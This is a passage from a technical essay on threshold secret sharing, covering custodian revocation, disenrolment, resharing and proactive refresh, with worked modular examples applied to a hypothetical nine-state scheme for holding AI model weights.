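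The theorem that one silent departure leaves a t-of-(n − 1) scheme is consistent with the limit of t − m. The theorem covers only groups of remaining custodians, whereas the limit also covers groups that include the leaver. If somebody might use the old share, the scheme is still t-of-n.

Revoking a custodian is different from ending their participation. Participation ends when the other custodians no longer ask for the share or count on having it, so a letter of resignation is enough. A custodian has been revoked when the old share, whoever holds it, can no longer help any group recover the secret in violation of the current rule. If the secret stays the same, revocation needs something beyond the shares themselves.

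In the 6-of-9 reading of Forethought's plan, one state's silent departure appears to leave a 6-of-8 scheme. There are 28 groups of six among the remaining eight states. But the leaver and any five of the eight can also decrypt, which adds another 56 groups, twice as many as the treaty would now recognise. Further silent departures widen the gap:

| States that have left | Members needed if no leaver helps | Members needed if every leaver helps |
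|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 of 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| 4 | impossible, as only 5 remain | 2 |
| 5 | impossible | 1 |
| 6 | impossible | 0 |

A single state that leaves is no more powerful than it was as a member, because it still needs five partners to decrypt the model. The danger comes when several leave. After four silent departures, the five remaining states can't decrypt the model by themselves, while the four that left need only two of them to do so. After six, the states that left can decrypt it without any remaining member.

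Deployed systems face the same limit. SSV Network splits the signing key of an Ethereum validator, a participant that helps to confirm transactions, among a group of operators called a cluster. According to SSV Network's *Update Operators*, a validator's owner can switch to different operators, but the old key shares can't be changed or revoked and remain valid if enough of them are combined. The page advises owners not to change more than two operators in a cluster. In its example, any three of the four shares are enough to sign, so three departed operators could sign on their own, while two would need one more old share. The advice doesn't prevent a current operator who kept an old share from supplying it.

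### Which changes can keep the secret

Martin states the lemma's principle for any access structure, not only thresholds: if a group is authorised before a change but not after it, the secret must change. Γ is the list of authorised groups before the change, and Γ′ is the list after it. Both lists treat leavers as possible participants. The secret can stay the same only if every group in Γ is also in Γ′.

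To test a proposed change, then, one looks for a group that would lose access:

| Change of rule | A group that would lose access | Can the secret stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 to 2-of-4 | none | yes, if the leaver's share is published |
| 3-of-5 to 3-of-4 | the leaver and any two others | no |
| 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 | any three custodians | no |
| Developer and two of four trustees, to developer and two of three | the developer, the departed trustee and one other | no |
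| Developer and two of four trustees, to any two trustees | none | yes, if the developer's number is published |
| 6-of-9 to the United States and any five others | any six states without the United States | no |
| The United States and any five others, to 6-of-9 | none | yes, if the United States cooperates |

The last two rows matter to anyone drafting such a treaty, because nine states that start with a plain 6-of-9 scheme can't give the United States a veto later without changing the secret. They can, however, remove a veto that already exists. Suppose the United States holds one random number and the other eight states hold 5-of-8 shares of the rest of the secret. The United States could give up its veto by privately splitting its number among the eight so that any six can rebuild it. Any six of the nine states could then decrypt, but no five could. Because a rule can be relaxed but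 not tightened under the same secret, drafters who are unsure have a reason to start with the stricter one, though this makes an early loss of shares more dangerous.

Adding members can cause the same problem as removing them. *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* (Desmedt and Jajodia, 1997) gives the example of an organisation that decides by majority and keeps admitting members, as the United Nations has done, so its threshold has to rise. If the AGI project admitted a tenth founder, two thirds would mean seven states instead of six, and every group of six founders would have to lose a power it already had.

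In *Threshold changeable secret sharing schemes revisited* (2012), Zhang, Chee and colleagues examined schemes designed to raise the threshold without changing the secret. Each custodian starts with a longer share and later shortens it by a public rule. In an example of their own construction, the threshold rises from two custodians to three, and the secret is the pair (7, 5), the first two coefficients of 7 + 5x + 2x². Each custodian receives a point on that parabola and a point on a helper line, 7 + 3x. Custodian 1 holds 14 and 10, and custodian 2 holds 25 and 13.

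Together, the two custodians can find the helper line from their values on it, 10 and 13. They subtract these from their values on the parabola, which leaves 4 and 12, and then divide by their x-values, 1 and 2, to get 4 and 6. These are the values of the line 2 + 2x at those two points. Multiplying that line by x and adding the helper line gives the parabola, and so the secret. To raise the threshold from two custodians to three, everyone deletes their point on the helper line.

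If custodians 1 and 2 keep their helper points, however, they can recover the secret whenever they like. Zhang and colleagues point out that many earlier schemes have this weakness. Even if both custodians delete their helper points, the scheme isn't perfect. From 14 and 25 alone, they can work out that three times the first coefficient plus twice the second is 0 modulo 31. That leaves 31 possible pairs out of 961, so they have learned half of the secret.

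### Ways round the lemma

The direct remedy is to change the secret. Li and Poovendran, in *Disenrollment with Perfect Forward Secrecy in Threshold Schemes*, recommend treating a departed member's share as if it were public, so keeping the threshold at t requires a new key. The custodians then need new shares, either delivered privately or, with disenrolment, derived from material that the dealer issued at the start. This remedy also assumes that the old secret no longer opens anything worth having. A new wrapping key doesn't protect the weights from someone who kept a copy of the file encrypted under the old key. An old signing key has to be withdrawn everywhere machines still accept it.

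The secret can stay the same if enough custodians erase their old shares, because the proof applies only when a group still has its old shares. In Desmedt and Jajodia's method for giving a new group fresh shares of the same secret, the old custodians erase their shares at the end. Desmedt and Jajodia show that erasure by a blocking set is enough. For the nine states, a blocking set is four, so if four of the eight remaining states erase their shares, at most five old shares survive, including the leaver's.

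In the mailing-list post *Is this the first ever practically-deployed use of a threshold scheme?*, Lange (2010) answered a question about a 4-of-7 scheme in which one share had appeared on the web. The leak had in effect left a 3-of-6 scheme. The questioner wanted to make it 4-of-6 without a new key ceremony, but thought four custodians would have to destroy key material, "a coordination nightmare". Lange replied that resharing makes this easy if the system allows for it. Resharing avoids the ceremony, but four of the six custodians must still destroy their old shares, since any three of them plus the one on the web would give the key.

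Resharing relies on holders deleting their old shares, and no calculation on the new shares can confirm that they did. Blockchain Commons' *Resharing Shares* gives an example in which Alice and Bob drop Eve from a 2-of-3 signing group and admit Carol. Eve's old share is harmless if Alice and Bob both delete theirs, but if Bob secretly keeps his, he and Eve can sign together. A contributor to the SSV Network forum discussion *Revisiting the Operator Marketplace and Fee Models* calls the discarding of old shares "an operational assumption, not a cryptographic guarantee". Backups make this assumption harder to satisfy. According to Ripple's documentation for its custody wallet, customers' encrypted backups stay valid after resharing because the underlying key is the same. The backups still contain the shares from the original group's devices. This helps after a fire, but it also means that deleting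 the shares from those devices doesn't destroy every copy.

A scheme can also make recovery depend on a third party. In the model that Zhang and colleagues recommend, the dealer stays involved, and no group can recover anything until the dealer sends a message. Suppose the dealer hides the secret 7 in two ways. Each custodian gets a 3-of-5 share of 19, which is 7 + 12, and a 4-of-5 share of 27, which is 7 + 20. The dealer keeps the 12 and the 20. If nobody has left when the custodians need the secret, the dealer publishes 12, and any three custodians can recover 19 and subtract 12 to get 7.

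If custodian 5 has left, the dealer revokes their shares by publishing 20 and custodian 5's share of 27, and never releases the 12. Any three of the remaining four custodians now have the four points they need to find 27, and they subtract 20 to get the secret, which is still 7. Custodian 5 and two accomplices have only three points, because custodian 5 already held the published share. Their other shares give them 19, but they can't get the secret from it without the 12.

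This doesn't contradict the lemma. No group of custodians was authorised before the dealer's message, so none lost the ability to recover the secret. In effect, the dealer belonged to every authorised set and had a veto. The custodians must therefore assume that the dealer will be available when they need the secret, will refuse the wrong groups, and won't leak the hidden numbers to a custodian who has left. That is a lot to assume for nine states that split the weights because they didn't trust any one state among them to hold them. A machine that checks each request raises similar questions, which matter most for shutdown keys.

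The protection also works only once. After the dealer sends the message, groups of custodians can recover the secret by themselves, and Zhang and colleagues call a new secret "inevitable" if the rule must then be tightened again. Li and Poovendran, who use a separate hidden number for each period, prove that the activating message must be at least as long as the secret. The minimum is therefore 32 bytes for a typical key and a terabyte for a terabyte of model weights.

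## Can a removal be prepared in advance, so that a public message is enough?

A public message is enough if the dealer planned for removals at the start and the secret is allowed to change. When the dealer hands out the shares, each custodian also receives extra private material. A later public announcement lets the remaining custodians switch to a new secret. The removed custodian can read the announcement too, but learns nothing about the new secret from it. Blakley and colleagues presented this method, called disenrolment, in 1992 for groups that would find it impractical to set up private channels a second time. Barwick and colleagues mention root keys, whose shares a dealer may have handed over in person to people in different countries.

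A t-of-n scheme that allows L removals has L + 1 secrets, K₀ to K_L, and L public messages. After removal number i:

- any t of the remaining custodians can compute Kᵢ from their original shares and the messages so far;
- any t − 1 of them learn nothing about Kᵢ, even if every removed custodian helps.

Publishing a departing custodian's share lowers the threshold but leaves the secret unchanged. Under disenrolment, the independence lemma requires the secret to change, and the threshold stays at t. At least t custodians must therefore remain, so a 6-of-9 scheme allows three removals, after which all six remaining states must agree. To keep the requirement at two thirds of the remaining states, a treaty would have to lower the threshold as states leave.

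### How much each custodian must store

Blakley and colleagues proved that each share must be at least L + 1 times as long as one secret. Suppose a custodian and t − 1 others all stay to the end. The others know nothing about K₀ until this custodian joins them, and then they know all of it, so the custodian's share must contain at least as many bits as K₀. If the others are then given K₀ and the first public message, they still know nothing about K₁, but the same share again reveals all of it. The bits that reveal K₁ must be additional, because the others already knew K₀. The argument repeats for every secret up to K_L. Since any custodian might be the one who stays, the bound applies to all of them.

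In symbols, let S be the custodian's share, A the shares of the t − 1 others, P₁ to P_L the messages and m the length of a secret in bits. I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. Then:

H(S) ≥ Σ I(Kᵢ; S | A, P₁…Pᵢ, K₀…Kᵢ₋₁) = (L + 1)m, summing over i from 0 to L

The step that needs care is the claim that knowing the earlier secrets doesn't help the t − 1 other custodians guess the next one. Li and Poovendran, in *Broadcast Enforced Threshold Schemes with Disenrollment*, found that the original proof of this step fails because it uses a formula that holds only for t or more custodians, and here there are t − 1. They repair the proof by adding the most recently removed custodian to the group. With that custodian's help, the t − 1 others can recover every earlier secret but, by definition, learn nothing about the new one.

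For a 256-bit key and five removals, each share is 6 × 256 = 1,536 bits, or 192 bytes, which is trivial. For a terabyte of weights shared directly, each custodian's share is six terabytes. The dealer would also need a new, unrelated terabyte to replace the weights at each removal, and a developer can't swap a trained model for random data the way it can swap one key for another.

### Encrypting new shares with pads

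Blakley and colleagues credit the simplest construction to a conversation with E. G. Brickell and D. R. Stinson. At setup, each custodian receives an ordinary share and L random numbers, called pads, each as long as the secret. To remove someone, the dealer chooses a new secret, makes new shares for the custodians who remain, adds each new share to its owner's next unused pad and publishes the sums. Each owner subtracts the pad to get the new share. To anyone without the pad, a sum is consistent with every possible share.

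Suppose the dealer of the 3-of-5 scheme removes custodian 5 and replaces the secret 7 with 11. The dealer draws the polynomial 11 + 4x + x² and, working modulo 31 as before, publishes the last column:

| Custodian | New share | Pad from setup | Published sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 19 | 4 |
| 2 | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| 3 | 1 | 21 | 22 |
| 4 | 12 | 27 | 8 |

Custodians 1, 2 and 3 subtract their pads and compute 3·16 − 3·23 + 1 = −20, which is 11. Custodian 5 also has a pad, but none of the published sums uses it. If custodians 1 and 2 help custodian 5, the three can still recover the old secret, 7, from their old shares. But they have only two points on the new parabola, so they learn nothing about the new secret, 11.

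### Using a higher threshold for the next secret

Keith Martin's construction uses contraction, in which publishing a share lowers the threshold by one. A dealer who wants a threshold of three after a removal can share the next secret with a threshold of four, then publish the leaver's share of that secret when the removal happens.

In the example, each custodian would receive two numbers at setup: the usual 3-of-5 share of 7 and a 4-of-5 share of 11. If the dealer uses the cubic 11 + 4x + x² + 2x³ for the 11, these second shares are 18, 8, 24, 16 and 27. To remove custodian 5, the dealer publishes the 27 and tells everyone to switch to the new secret. Any three remaining custodians now have the four points they need. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 compute

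27·18 + 26·8 + 18·24 + 23·27 = 1747, which is 11 modulo 31.

Custodian 5 and two accomplices have only three points, because custodian 5's point is now public. The dealer has to publish that particular point, because publishing any other point on the cubic would also lower the threshold to three but leave custodian 5 with a share that counted towards it.

To allow more removals, the dealer shares secret number i with a threshold of t + i. At removal i, the dealer publishes the shares of that secret held by all i removed custodians. This is Blakley and colleagues' trimmed version of Martin's scheme. In Martin's original, every secret has a threshold of t + L, and the dealer makes up the difference by also publishing spare points that no custodian ever held. In both versions, each custodian stores L + 1 shares, the least possible.

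Preparing a separate scheme for every group that might remain would require far more shares. With ten custodians and up to five removals, each custodian would have to store 382 shares instead of six.

### How long the public message must be

Blakley and colleagues conjectured that the message for the i-th removal must be at least as long as i secrets. Li and Poovendran (2003), in *A Note on Threshold Schemes with Disenrollment*, pointed out that existing constructions contradict this. The pad method publishes one sum for each remaining custodian, so with ten custodians the sixth removal takes four sums, whereas the conjecture requires a message at least as long as six secrets.

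A dealer can publish fewer numbers by using the pads themselves as the new shares, a method Li and Poovendran describe in their paper on forward secrecy. The pads of custodians 1, 2 and 3 are 19, 6 and 21. Like any three points, they lie on a parabola, and its value at zero is 29. To turn 29 into 11, the dealer tells these three custodians to add 13 to their pads. Custodian 4's pad, 27, isn't on the parabola, so the dealer tells custodian 4 to add 19 instead. The new shares are 1, 19, 3 and 15, and any three of them give 11. The dealer has published two numbers instead of four. In general, this method takes n − i − t + 1 numbers at removal i.

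Barwick, Jackson and colleagues settled the question in 2002 with a revised version of the conjecture. If shares are as short as possible, the messages for all removals up to number i must together be at least as long as

Σ min(l, n − l − t + 1) secrets, summing over l from 1 to i.

For a 3-of-10 scheme with five removals, the lengths are as follows, in multiples of one secret:

| Removal | New shares under pads | Pads as new shares | Higher thresholds | Term in the lower bound |
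|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 35 | 25 | 15 | 13 |

A dealer can meet the bound by preparing higher thresholds for the first four removals and a pad for the fifth. For a 256-bit key, all five messages then total 416 bytes. As with storage, message length only becomes a problem if the secret is the size of a model.

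Barwick and colleagues (2005) examined how much the dealer must know in advance about a single change. If the dealer knows at setup that exactly one custodian will leave and the threshold will stay the same, a message as long as one secret is enough. If the dealer knows only that some custodians may leave, the message must be n′ − t′ + 1 secrets long, where n′ and t′ are the new membership and threshold. Removing one custodian from a 3-of-10 scheme then takes a message seven secrets long instead of one. Each share is two secrets long in both cases. According to Martin's tabulation, a dealer who also wants to be able to raise the threshold needs neither a longer message nor larger shares.

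### Why a newcomer can't join by broadcast

None of this works for adding a custodian who received nothing at setup, because that newcomer knows only what the public knows. If the newcomer and t − 1 existing custodians could recover the secret, those t − 1 could recover it without the newcomer by reading the public announcements themselves.

Barwick and colleagues list three ways around this. The dealer can open a private channel to the newcomer, or existing custodians can privately pass on what the newcomer needs. The third way is for the dealer to give a key at setup to everyone who might ever join. These "sleeping participants" hold no share until the dealer broadcasts one encrypted under that key. An AI treaty could use this method for states expected to join later, but the drafters would have to name those states at setup.

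### Custodians who pool their shares early

Martin's method has a weakness that the definition of disenrolment doesn't rule out. In the example, the custodians hold 4-of-5 shares of the next secret from the start. If custodians 1, 2, 3 and 5 pool these shares while all five are still members, they learn that the next secret is 11. If the dealer later removes custodian 5 and moves the group to the new secret, custodian 5 already knows it.

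Li and Poovendran showed that the trimmed version of the method always lets any t + i custodians who exchange shares compute every secret up to Kᵢ, whether or not anyone has left. So in a 3-of-10 scheme prepared for five removals, eight custodians can compute all six secrets on the first day.

How much this matters is debatable. Barwick and colleagues leave it out of their 2005 model, arguing that a future secret usually has no meaning until the dealer brings it into use. A backup master key, for example, protects nothing until it has encrypted something. Also, any group of t + i custodians includes at least t who are still members after i removals, and they could tell a removed colleague the new secret. But neither point covers the case where custodians pool their shares while they are on good terms and fall out afterwards. By then the new secret is protecting something, and custodian 5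 doesn't need anyone's help to learn it.

The dealer can prevent this by hiding the next secret behind a random number, called a mask, and publishing the mask only at the removal. If the cubic's 11 were a secret of 2 plus a mask of 9, custodians who pooled their shares early would find 11 and learn nothing about the 2. At the removal, the dealer would publish custodian 5's share, 27, and the mask, 9. Li and Poovendran formally require that all n shares and all earlier messages together reveal nothing about the next secret. They prove that if shares are also as short as possible, message i must be at least min(i + 1, n − i − t + 1) secrets long, provided that the earlier messages were at their own minimums. In the 3-of-10 example, this raises the total from 13 secrets to 16.

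Masks only postpone the problem, as Li and Poovendran acknowledge. The custodians who pooled their shares already have the masked secret, so once the dealer publishes the mask, 9, custodian 5 can subtract it like everyone else. If the dealer knows who has colluded, it may be able to shut them out by skipping ahead to a secret with a higher threshold. But if t + L custodians have pooled everything, no such secret is left, and the dealer can only withhold the next mask from the whole group.

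Pads don't have this weakness. They contain no information about future secrets, which the dealer may not have chosen yet, so pooling them early reveals nothing about those secrets. The dealer can also remove any number of custodians at once by publishing nothing for their pads, so five pads cover five rounds of removals, however many people leave in each. Li and Poovendran prove that this ability requires longer messages. With the shortest possible shares, and earlier messages again at their minimum lengths, the length of each message, measured in secrets, must be at least the number of remaining custodians minus t, plus one. For five single removals from the 3-of-10 scheme, the messages total 25 times the length of the secret, the same as when pads are used as new shares. With a short key, the extra length is negligible, so pads are the better choice.

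The scheme that Miller and Chou published in January 2026 shows the same difficulty in an extreme form. It has everything disenrolment uses, including private data that everyone holds from the start, public messages and a new secret at each step, but it can only add authorised groups. To recover a secret, a group first reconstructs all of the dealer's random data, and the dealer computes every later secret from those data. Once a group has been authorised, it can therefore work out every later secret, and no later message can exclude it.

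### Shorter shares if encryption is good enough

The bounds on storage assume that an opponent may have unlimited computing power. If the custodians rely on encryption that nobody can break in practice, they can store much less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dealer give each custodian one encryption key at setup and use it to encrypt that custodian's new share at every later change. With a 256-bit secret and a 256-bit encryption key, each custodian stores 512 bits, regardless of the number of removals.

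Encryption also removes the obstacle to newcomers. With public-key encryption, a newcomer can generate a pair of keys, publish the one that encrypts and keep the one that decrypts. The dealer can then broadcast a share that only the newcomer can read. The newcomer now has private material, but didn't need a private channel to get it. The dealer must still make sure that the published key belongs to the newcomer and not an impostor.

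For very large secrets, Zhang and colleagues build on a method by Hugo Krawczyk. The dealer encrypts the file, then uses information dispersal to cut the result into pieces, any t of which are enough to rebuild it. Only the key is shared by a perfect scheme. Each custodian stores a piece 1/t the size of the file and a share of the key. *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (2025) formally defines information dispersal, as well as threshold schemes with both kinds of security.

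Zhang and colleagues extend this to a scheme where the dealer chooses the threshold at the time of recovery. For N possible thresholds, the largest being T, each share is N/(T − 1) times as long as the secret. A 6-of-9 group would need the thresholds 6, 7, 8 and 9 to keep requiring six states' consent after up to three departures. The dealer would publish the leavers' shares and activate the threshold equal to six plus the number of leavers. Each share would be 4/8 as long as the secret, so each state would store half a terabyte for a terabyte of weights. Zhang and colleagues compare this with two perfect schemes. Each state would store four terabytes in the first and only one in the second, but the second would usually need a longer public message. The secret stays the same in this version, but as in their other schemes of this kind, it is protected only until the first recovery.

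### The dealer has to stay

All these methods assume that someone is still there to send the message. With pads, the sender chooses the new secret and therefore knows it. Anyone who knows a wrapping key and can obtain the encrypted weights can decrypt them without the custodians' help. The dealer also decides in practice who is removed. A treaty may require a vote before an expulsion, but the dealer can still publish sums for eight states and leave out the ninth without a vote.

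The dealer's records are a further risk. If the dealer loses the list of pads, they can't remove anyone until private channels are available again. A thief who copies the list can't learn the current secret from it, but can subtract the pads from every later announcement and learn each new secret without anyone noticing. Martin's method is riskier, because a dealer who keeps all the shares has every future secret on file from the first day.

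Murata and Shibata (2026), in *Two-Stage Secret Sharing*, calculate the least information a dealer must keep if new custodians are to join later, along with a second secret, while the old shares stay the same. Their scheme doesn't cover removals. The dealer must keep at least as much information about the first secret as the newcomers' shares alone reveal. If those shares reveal nothing, the dealer's records need not reveal anything either. In their 2-of-3 example, however, the dealer keeps the point on the line that is meant for the third custodian. A thief who stole that point and one custodian's share could recover the secret, so the dealer is in effect a custodian too until the third one arrives.

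In some cases the custodians could manage without the dealer. Under Martin's method without masks, the four remaining custodians in the example have enough points to determine the cubic, so they can compute and publish the missing 27 themselves. Li and Poovendran wanted to eliminate the property that makes this possible, which is that enough custodians can reach the next secret without a message from the dealer. The calculation takes more custodians than the usual threshold. In a 6-of-9 scheme, seven of the eight remaining states would have to take part in the first removal, and they would need a way to do the calculation without showing anyone their shares.

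A trusted dealer may be acceptable inside one company, where a security office already issues the keys, but for Forethought's nine states it would defeat the purpose of dividing the weights. Changing the secret can also be a problem when outsiders depend on it. *Pivot* (2026) is a design for a group of servers that jointly use one secret key. It avoids generating a new key when the membership changes, because a new key would also change the public key and every result the servers compute with the secret key.

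The custodians could instead carry out the dealer's calculations jointly, so that none of them sees the new secret. This would require private channels between them, which they could also use to give one another new shares of the existing secret.

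## How is a replacement brought in, and what does reissuing shares achieve?

Custodians who have private channels to one another can admit a replacement without a dealer. The method that takes the least work leaves every existing share unchanged and gives the newcomer another point on the same polynomial. Any t custodians can together compute that point from their shares, but it is hard to do so without revealing those shares to anyone, including the newcomer.

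### Another point on the old polynomial

Nojoumian, Stinson and Grainger, in *Unconditionally Secure Social Secret Sharing Scheme* (2010), published a protocol for this, which they call enrolment. Suppose custodian 5 has left the 3-of-5 scheme, and custodians 1, 2 and 3 want to give custodian 6 the polynomial's value at 6. The standard formula multiplies their shares by 6, −15 and 10:

6·14 − 15·25 + 10·9 = −201, which is 16 modulo 31.

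The three products are 22, 28 and 28 modulo 31. Custodian 1 can't simply send the 22 to the newcomer, who could divide it by 6 and learn that custodian 1's share is 14. Instead, each custodian splits the product into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other two:

| | Product | Piece for 1 | Piece for 2 | Piece for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian 1 | 22 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
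| Custodian 2 | 28 | 20 | 3 | 5 |
| Custodian 3 | 28 | 9 | 28 | 22 |
| Total (modulo 31) | 16 | 3 | 11 | 2 |

Each custodian adds up their column and sends the total to the newcomer, custodian 6, who adds 3, 11 and 2 to get 16. The newcomer sees three numbers that are random apart from their sum. If the custodians publish the totals instead, everyone learns the point. *On Dealer-free Dynamic Threshold Schemes* (Nojoumian and Stinson, 2012) uses this method to lower a threshold by one. The same steps would let custodians announce a departing custodian's share without exposing their own. This basic version works only if everyone follows the instructions, because a single wrong number would leave the newcomer with a useless share.

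Custodian 5's share, 20, is still a point on this polynomial. The official list is now custodians 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, any three of whom can recover the secret, but custodians 1, 5 and 6 can recover it too. Six working shares exist, so the scheme is now 3-of-6. In general, replacing one custodian this way turns a t-of-n scheme into a t-of-(n + 1) scheme. In the 6-of-9 reading of Forethought's plan, 84 groups of six would be authorised under the treaty to decrypt after the replacement, and another 126 groups that include the departed state would be able to decrypt without authorisation.

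The custodians can do somewhat better by giving the newcomer the leaver's own point. *Combinatorial Repairability for Threshold Schemes* (Stinson and Wei, 2016) uses the enrolment protocol to rebuild a lost share, and the protocol works equally well for a successor. If custodian 6 receives custodian 5's share, 20, the two hold the same number and count only once when they work together. For the nine states, the number of extra groups of six falls from 126 to 56. However, the leaver knows the successor's share and could pose as the successor wherever the share serves as proof of identity.

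### Redistribution to a new group

To put the newcomer on a different polynomial from the leaver, the custodians have to replace all the shares. Desmedt and Jajodia give the general method. For thresholds it works as follows, where t is the old threshold and t′ the new one:

1. Each of t old custodians treats their own share, sᵢ, as a secret. Custodian i draws a random polynomial gᵢ of degree at most t′ − 1 with gᵢ(0) = sᵢ.
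2. Custodian i privately sends the value gᵢ(j) to each member j of the new group.
3. Member j combines the pieces into a new share, sⱼ′ = Σ λᵢ · gᵢ(j), where the λᵢ are the multipliers that the old custodians would have used to recover the secret.
4. The old custodians erase their old shares and the pieces they dealt.

In the example, custodians 1, 2 and 3 hold 14, 25 and 9, and their multipliers are 3, −3 and 1. Suppose they draw g₁ = 14 + 3x + x², g₂ = 25 + 2x + 3x² and g₃ = 9 + 9x + 10x². The new group is custodians 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, again with a threshold of three:

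| New member | Piece from 1 | Piece from 2 | Piece from 3 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| 2 | 24 | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 27 | 2 | 17 |
| 4 | 11 | 19 | 19 | 26 |
| 6 | 6 | 21 | 20 | 6 |

Custodian 6, for instance, computes 3·6 − 3·21 + 20 = −25, which is 6 modulo 31. The new shares lie on the polynomial 3g₁ − 3g₂ + g₃, which is 7 + 12x + 4x². Its value at zero is the secret, 3·14 − 3·25 + 9, but nobody ever computes this sum. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can check the result from their new shares by computing 3·23 − 3·16 + 17 = 38, which is 7 modulo 31.

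Custodian 5 took no part in the reissue, so its old share, 20, is not on the new polynomial. If custodians 1 and 2 combine their new shares with it, using the multipliers for points 1, 2 and 5, they get 29 instead of the secret. Their two new shares leave every secret equally likely, and custodian 5's old share doesn't narrow the choice because it is a point on the old polynomial.

Desmedt and Jajodia's proof covers all linear schemes in which the old and new multipliers give the same result in either order. The new group can therefore have a different threshold, or a rule that isn't a threshold. RSA keys, which are commonly used for signing and decryption, are harder to redistribute. The arithmetic for the private key wraps round at a number that the custodians must not know, because anyone who knows it can compute the key. They have to share ordinary whole numbers instead and hide them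 with much larger random ones, so the shares get longer with every redistribution. When the number at which the arithmetic wraps round is public, as in the example, the shares stay the same length.

### Refreshing the same group's shares

Proactive refresh gives new shares to a group whose membership and threshold stay the same. It protects against a thief who breaks into one custodian this month and another next year. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995), in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, divide the life of a secret into periods and renew all the shares at the start of each. In their example, a secret has to last five years, and renewing the shares weekly cuts the time a thief has to steal enough of them from five years to one week.

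Each custodian draws a random polynomial whose value at zero is 0 and privately sends every other custodian the polynomial's value at that custodian's point. Each custodian then adds all the values at their own point to their share. Suppose that in the original 3-of-5 scheme these random polynomials add up to 6x + 4x². Custodians 1 to 5 then add 10, 28, 23, 26 and 6, and their shares become 24, 22, 1, 23 and 26. These lie on 7 + 11x + 6x², so the secret is still 7.

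The group can exclude custodian 5 by sending them nothing during the refresh, which leaves them with the outdated share, 20. The others can then enrol custodian 6, whose share is the new polynomial's value at 6, which is 10. Refreshing and then enrolling is therefore also a way to replace a custodian. Herzberg and colleagues use the opposite order when a server is replaced. The other servers first rebuild the old server's share for the new one, and then all the servers refresh.

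Refreshing shares can't lower the threshold. Nojoumian and Stinson adapt the method to raise it, by adding a polynomial of higher degree whose value at zero is still 0. Redistribution can raise or lower the threshold.

A dishonest custodian could corrupt a refresh by using a polynomial whose value at zero is, say, 3 instead of 0. The shared secret would change from 7 to 10, and nobody would notice until they needed it. Herzberg and colleagues prevent this with verifiable secret sharing, which lets recipients check what they have been sent. For each coefficient, the custodian publishes a fixed number raised to that power, modulo a large prime. Cryptographers believe that ordinary computers can't feasibly recover the coefficients from these results, but recipients can use them to test their own values. The test leaves out the constant term, so a polynomial that isn't 0 at zero fails. If a recipient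 complains, the sender must reveal the disputed value, and everyone can see which of them was lying.

These guarantees hold only while the attacker controls fewer than t custodians and fewer than half of the group in each period. A custodian whom the attacker controls during a renewal counts towards the limits for both the period before and the period after. Herzberg and colleagues' design has to survive t − 1 saboteurs. A 6-of-9 scheme doesn't fit it, because if five states sabotaged the scheme, the other four couldn't recover the secret. A 5-of-9 scheme would fit.

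### Refresh methods that leak

Some cryptographers wanted refresh methods that would stay secure against unlimited computing power, so they could not use disguised coefficients. *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov, Nikova and Preneel, 2007) describes how several of these methods failed. In the earliest, each custodian publishes values to prove that their polynomial is 0 at zero, but anyone can use those values to work out how much the refresh adds to the part of each share that recovers the secret. In the example, this would be like publishing the 6 added to custodian 5's share. A leaver who kept the old share, 20, could add 6 to get the current share, 26.

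Paolo D'Arco and Douglas Stinson discovered this attack and proposed two repairs, but Nikov and colleagues broke both. One repair gives each custodian a second version of the share, which can still be updated using the published values. The other has each custodian keep a running total of past refreshes for checking. A thief who steals both the share and the total can recover the dealer's original share with a simple multiplication and a subtraction. By robbing t custodians once each, even years apart, the thief can collect t original shares and recover the secret despite the refreshes.

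Nikov and colleagues also broke two methods based on resharing. In both, the checks tie each new share so closely to the old one that anyone with the old share can calculate the useful part of the new one. They note that all these schemes are safe against an attacker who controls the same custodians throughout. An expelled custodian is more dangerous because they have a share from an earlier period, can read every public message and may later find accomplices in the current group.

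Their own repair works, but it tolerates fewer bad custodians than disguised coefficients do. In a 6-of-9 scheme, it is secure if the attacker can read at most four shares in a period and make at most one custodian misbehave. Disguised coefficients raise these limits to five shares and three custodians, but provide weaker security. The higher limits are more useful for a group of states guarding a key.

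### Recent protocols and their costs

*Pivot*, published in August 2026, combines refresh with redistribution to a new committee, which may have a different threshold. The old servers multiply their shares by the λᵢ before splitting them, so the new servers only need to add up what they receive. Each old server must prove that it split its real share, and anyone can identify a server that didn't. Every request carries a certificate for the current set of shares, which prevents servers from accidentally mixing shares from before and after a change. The design assumes that fewer than t shares leak in any period and that honest servers erase their old shares.

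*Giskard* (2026), a design for training models across many computers, passes shares from one committee to the next and uses error correction to catch false pieces. This requires the polynomial's degree to be less than a quarter of the committee's size. A committee of nine could have a threshold of at most three, and a threshold of six would need at least 21 members.

In *Role-Based Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing with User Revocation* (He, Kodera and colleagues, 2025), a trusted dealer broadcasts encrypted updates, which users apply without contacting one another. In tests with 10, 60 and 100 users, each encrypted update stayed at about 4.9 kilobytes, though the accompanying list of valid members grew. The scheme allows for malicious users numbering up to a third of the threshold, which would be two in a 6-of-9 scheme.

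Its revocation method looks weak, however. Each user's own device checks whether the user is on the list, then adds zero to the update for a valid member or a nonzero number for a revoked one, which spoils the new share. But the encrypted updates are public, so a revoked user who had a valid share in the previous period could apparently leave that number out and get a working share. The dealer also knows the secret, which would rule the scheme out for Forethought's nine states.

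Without a dealer, the amount of data depends mainly on how many pieces the custodians exchange. When one of nine states leaves a 6-of-9 scheme, the basic protocols require the following private messages, not counting any checks:

| Operation | Numbers sent | For a 256-bit key | For a terabyte of shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six states enrol a newcomer on the old polynomial | 36 | 1,152 bytes | 36 terabytes |
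| Six states redistribute to all eight and a newcomer | 48 | 1,536 bytes | 48 terabytes |
| All eight states refresh, without a newcomer | 56 | 1,792 bytes | 56 terabytes |

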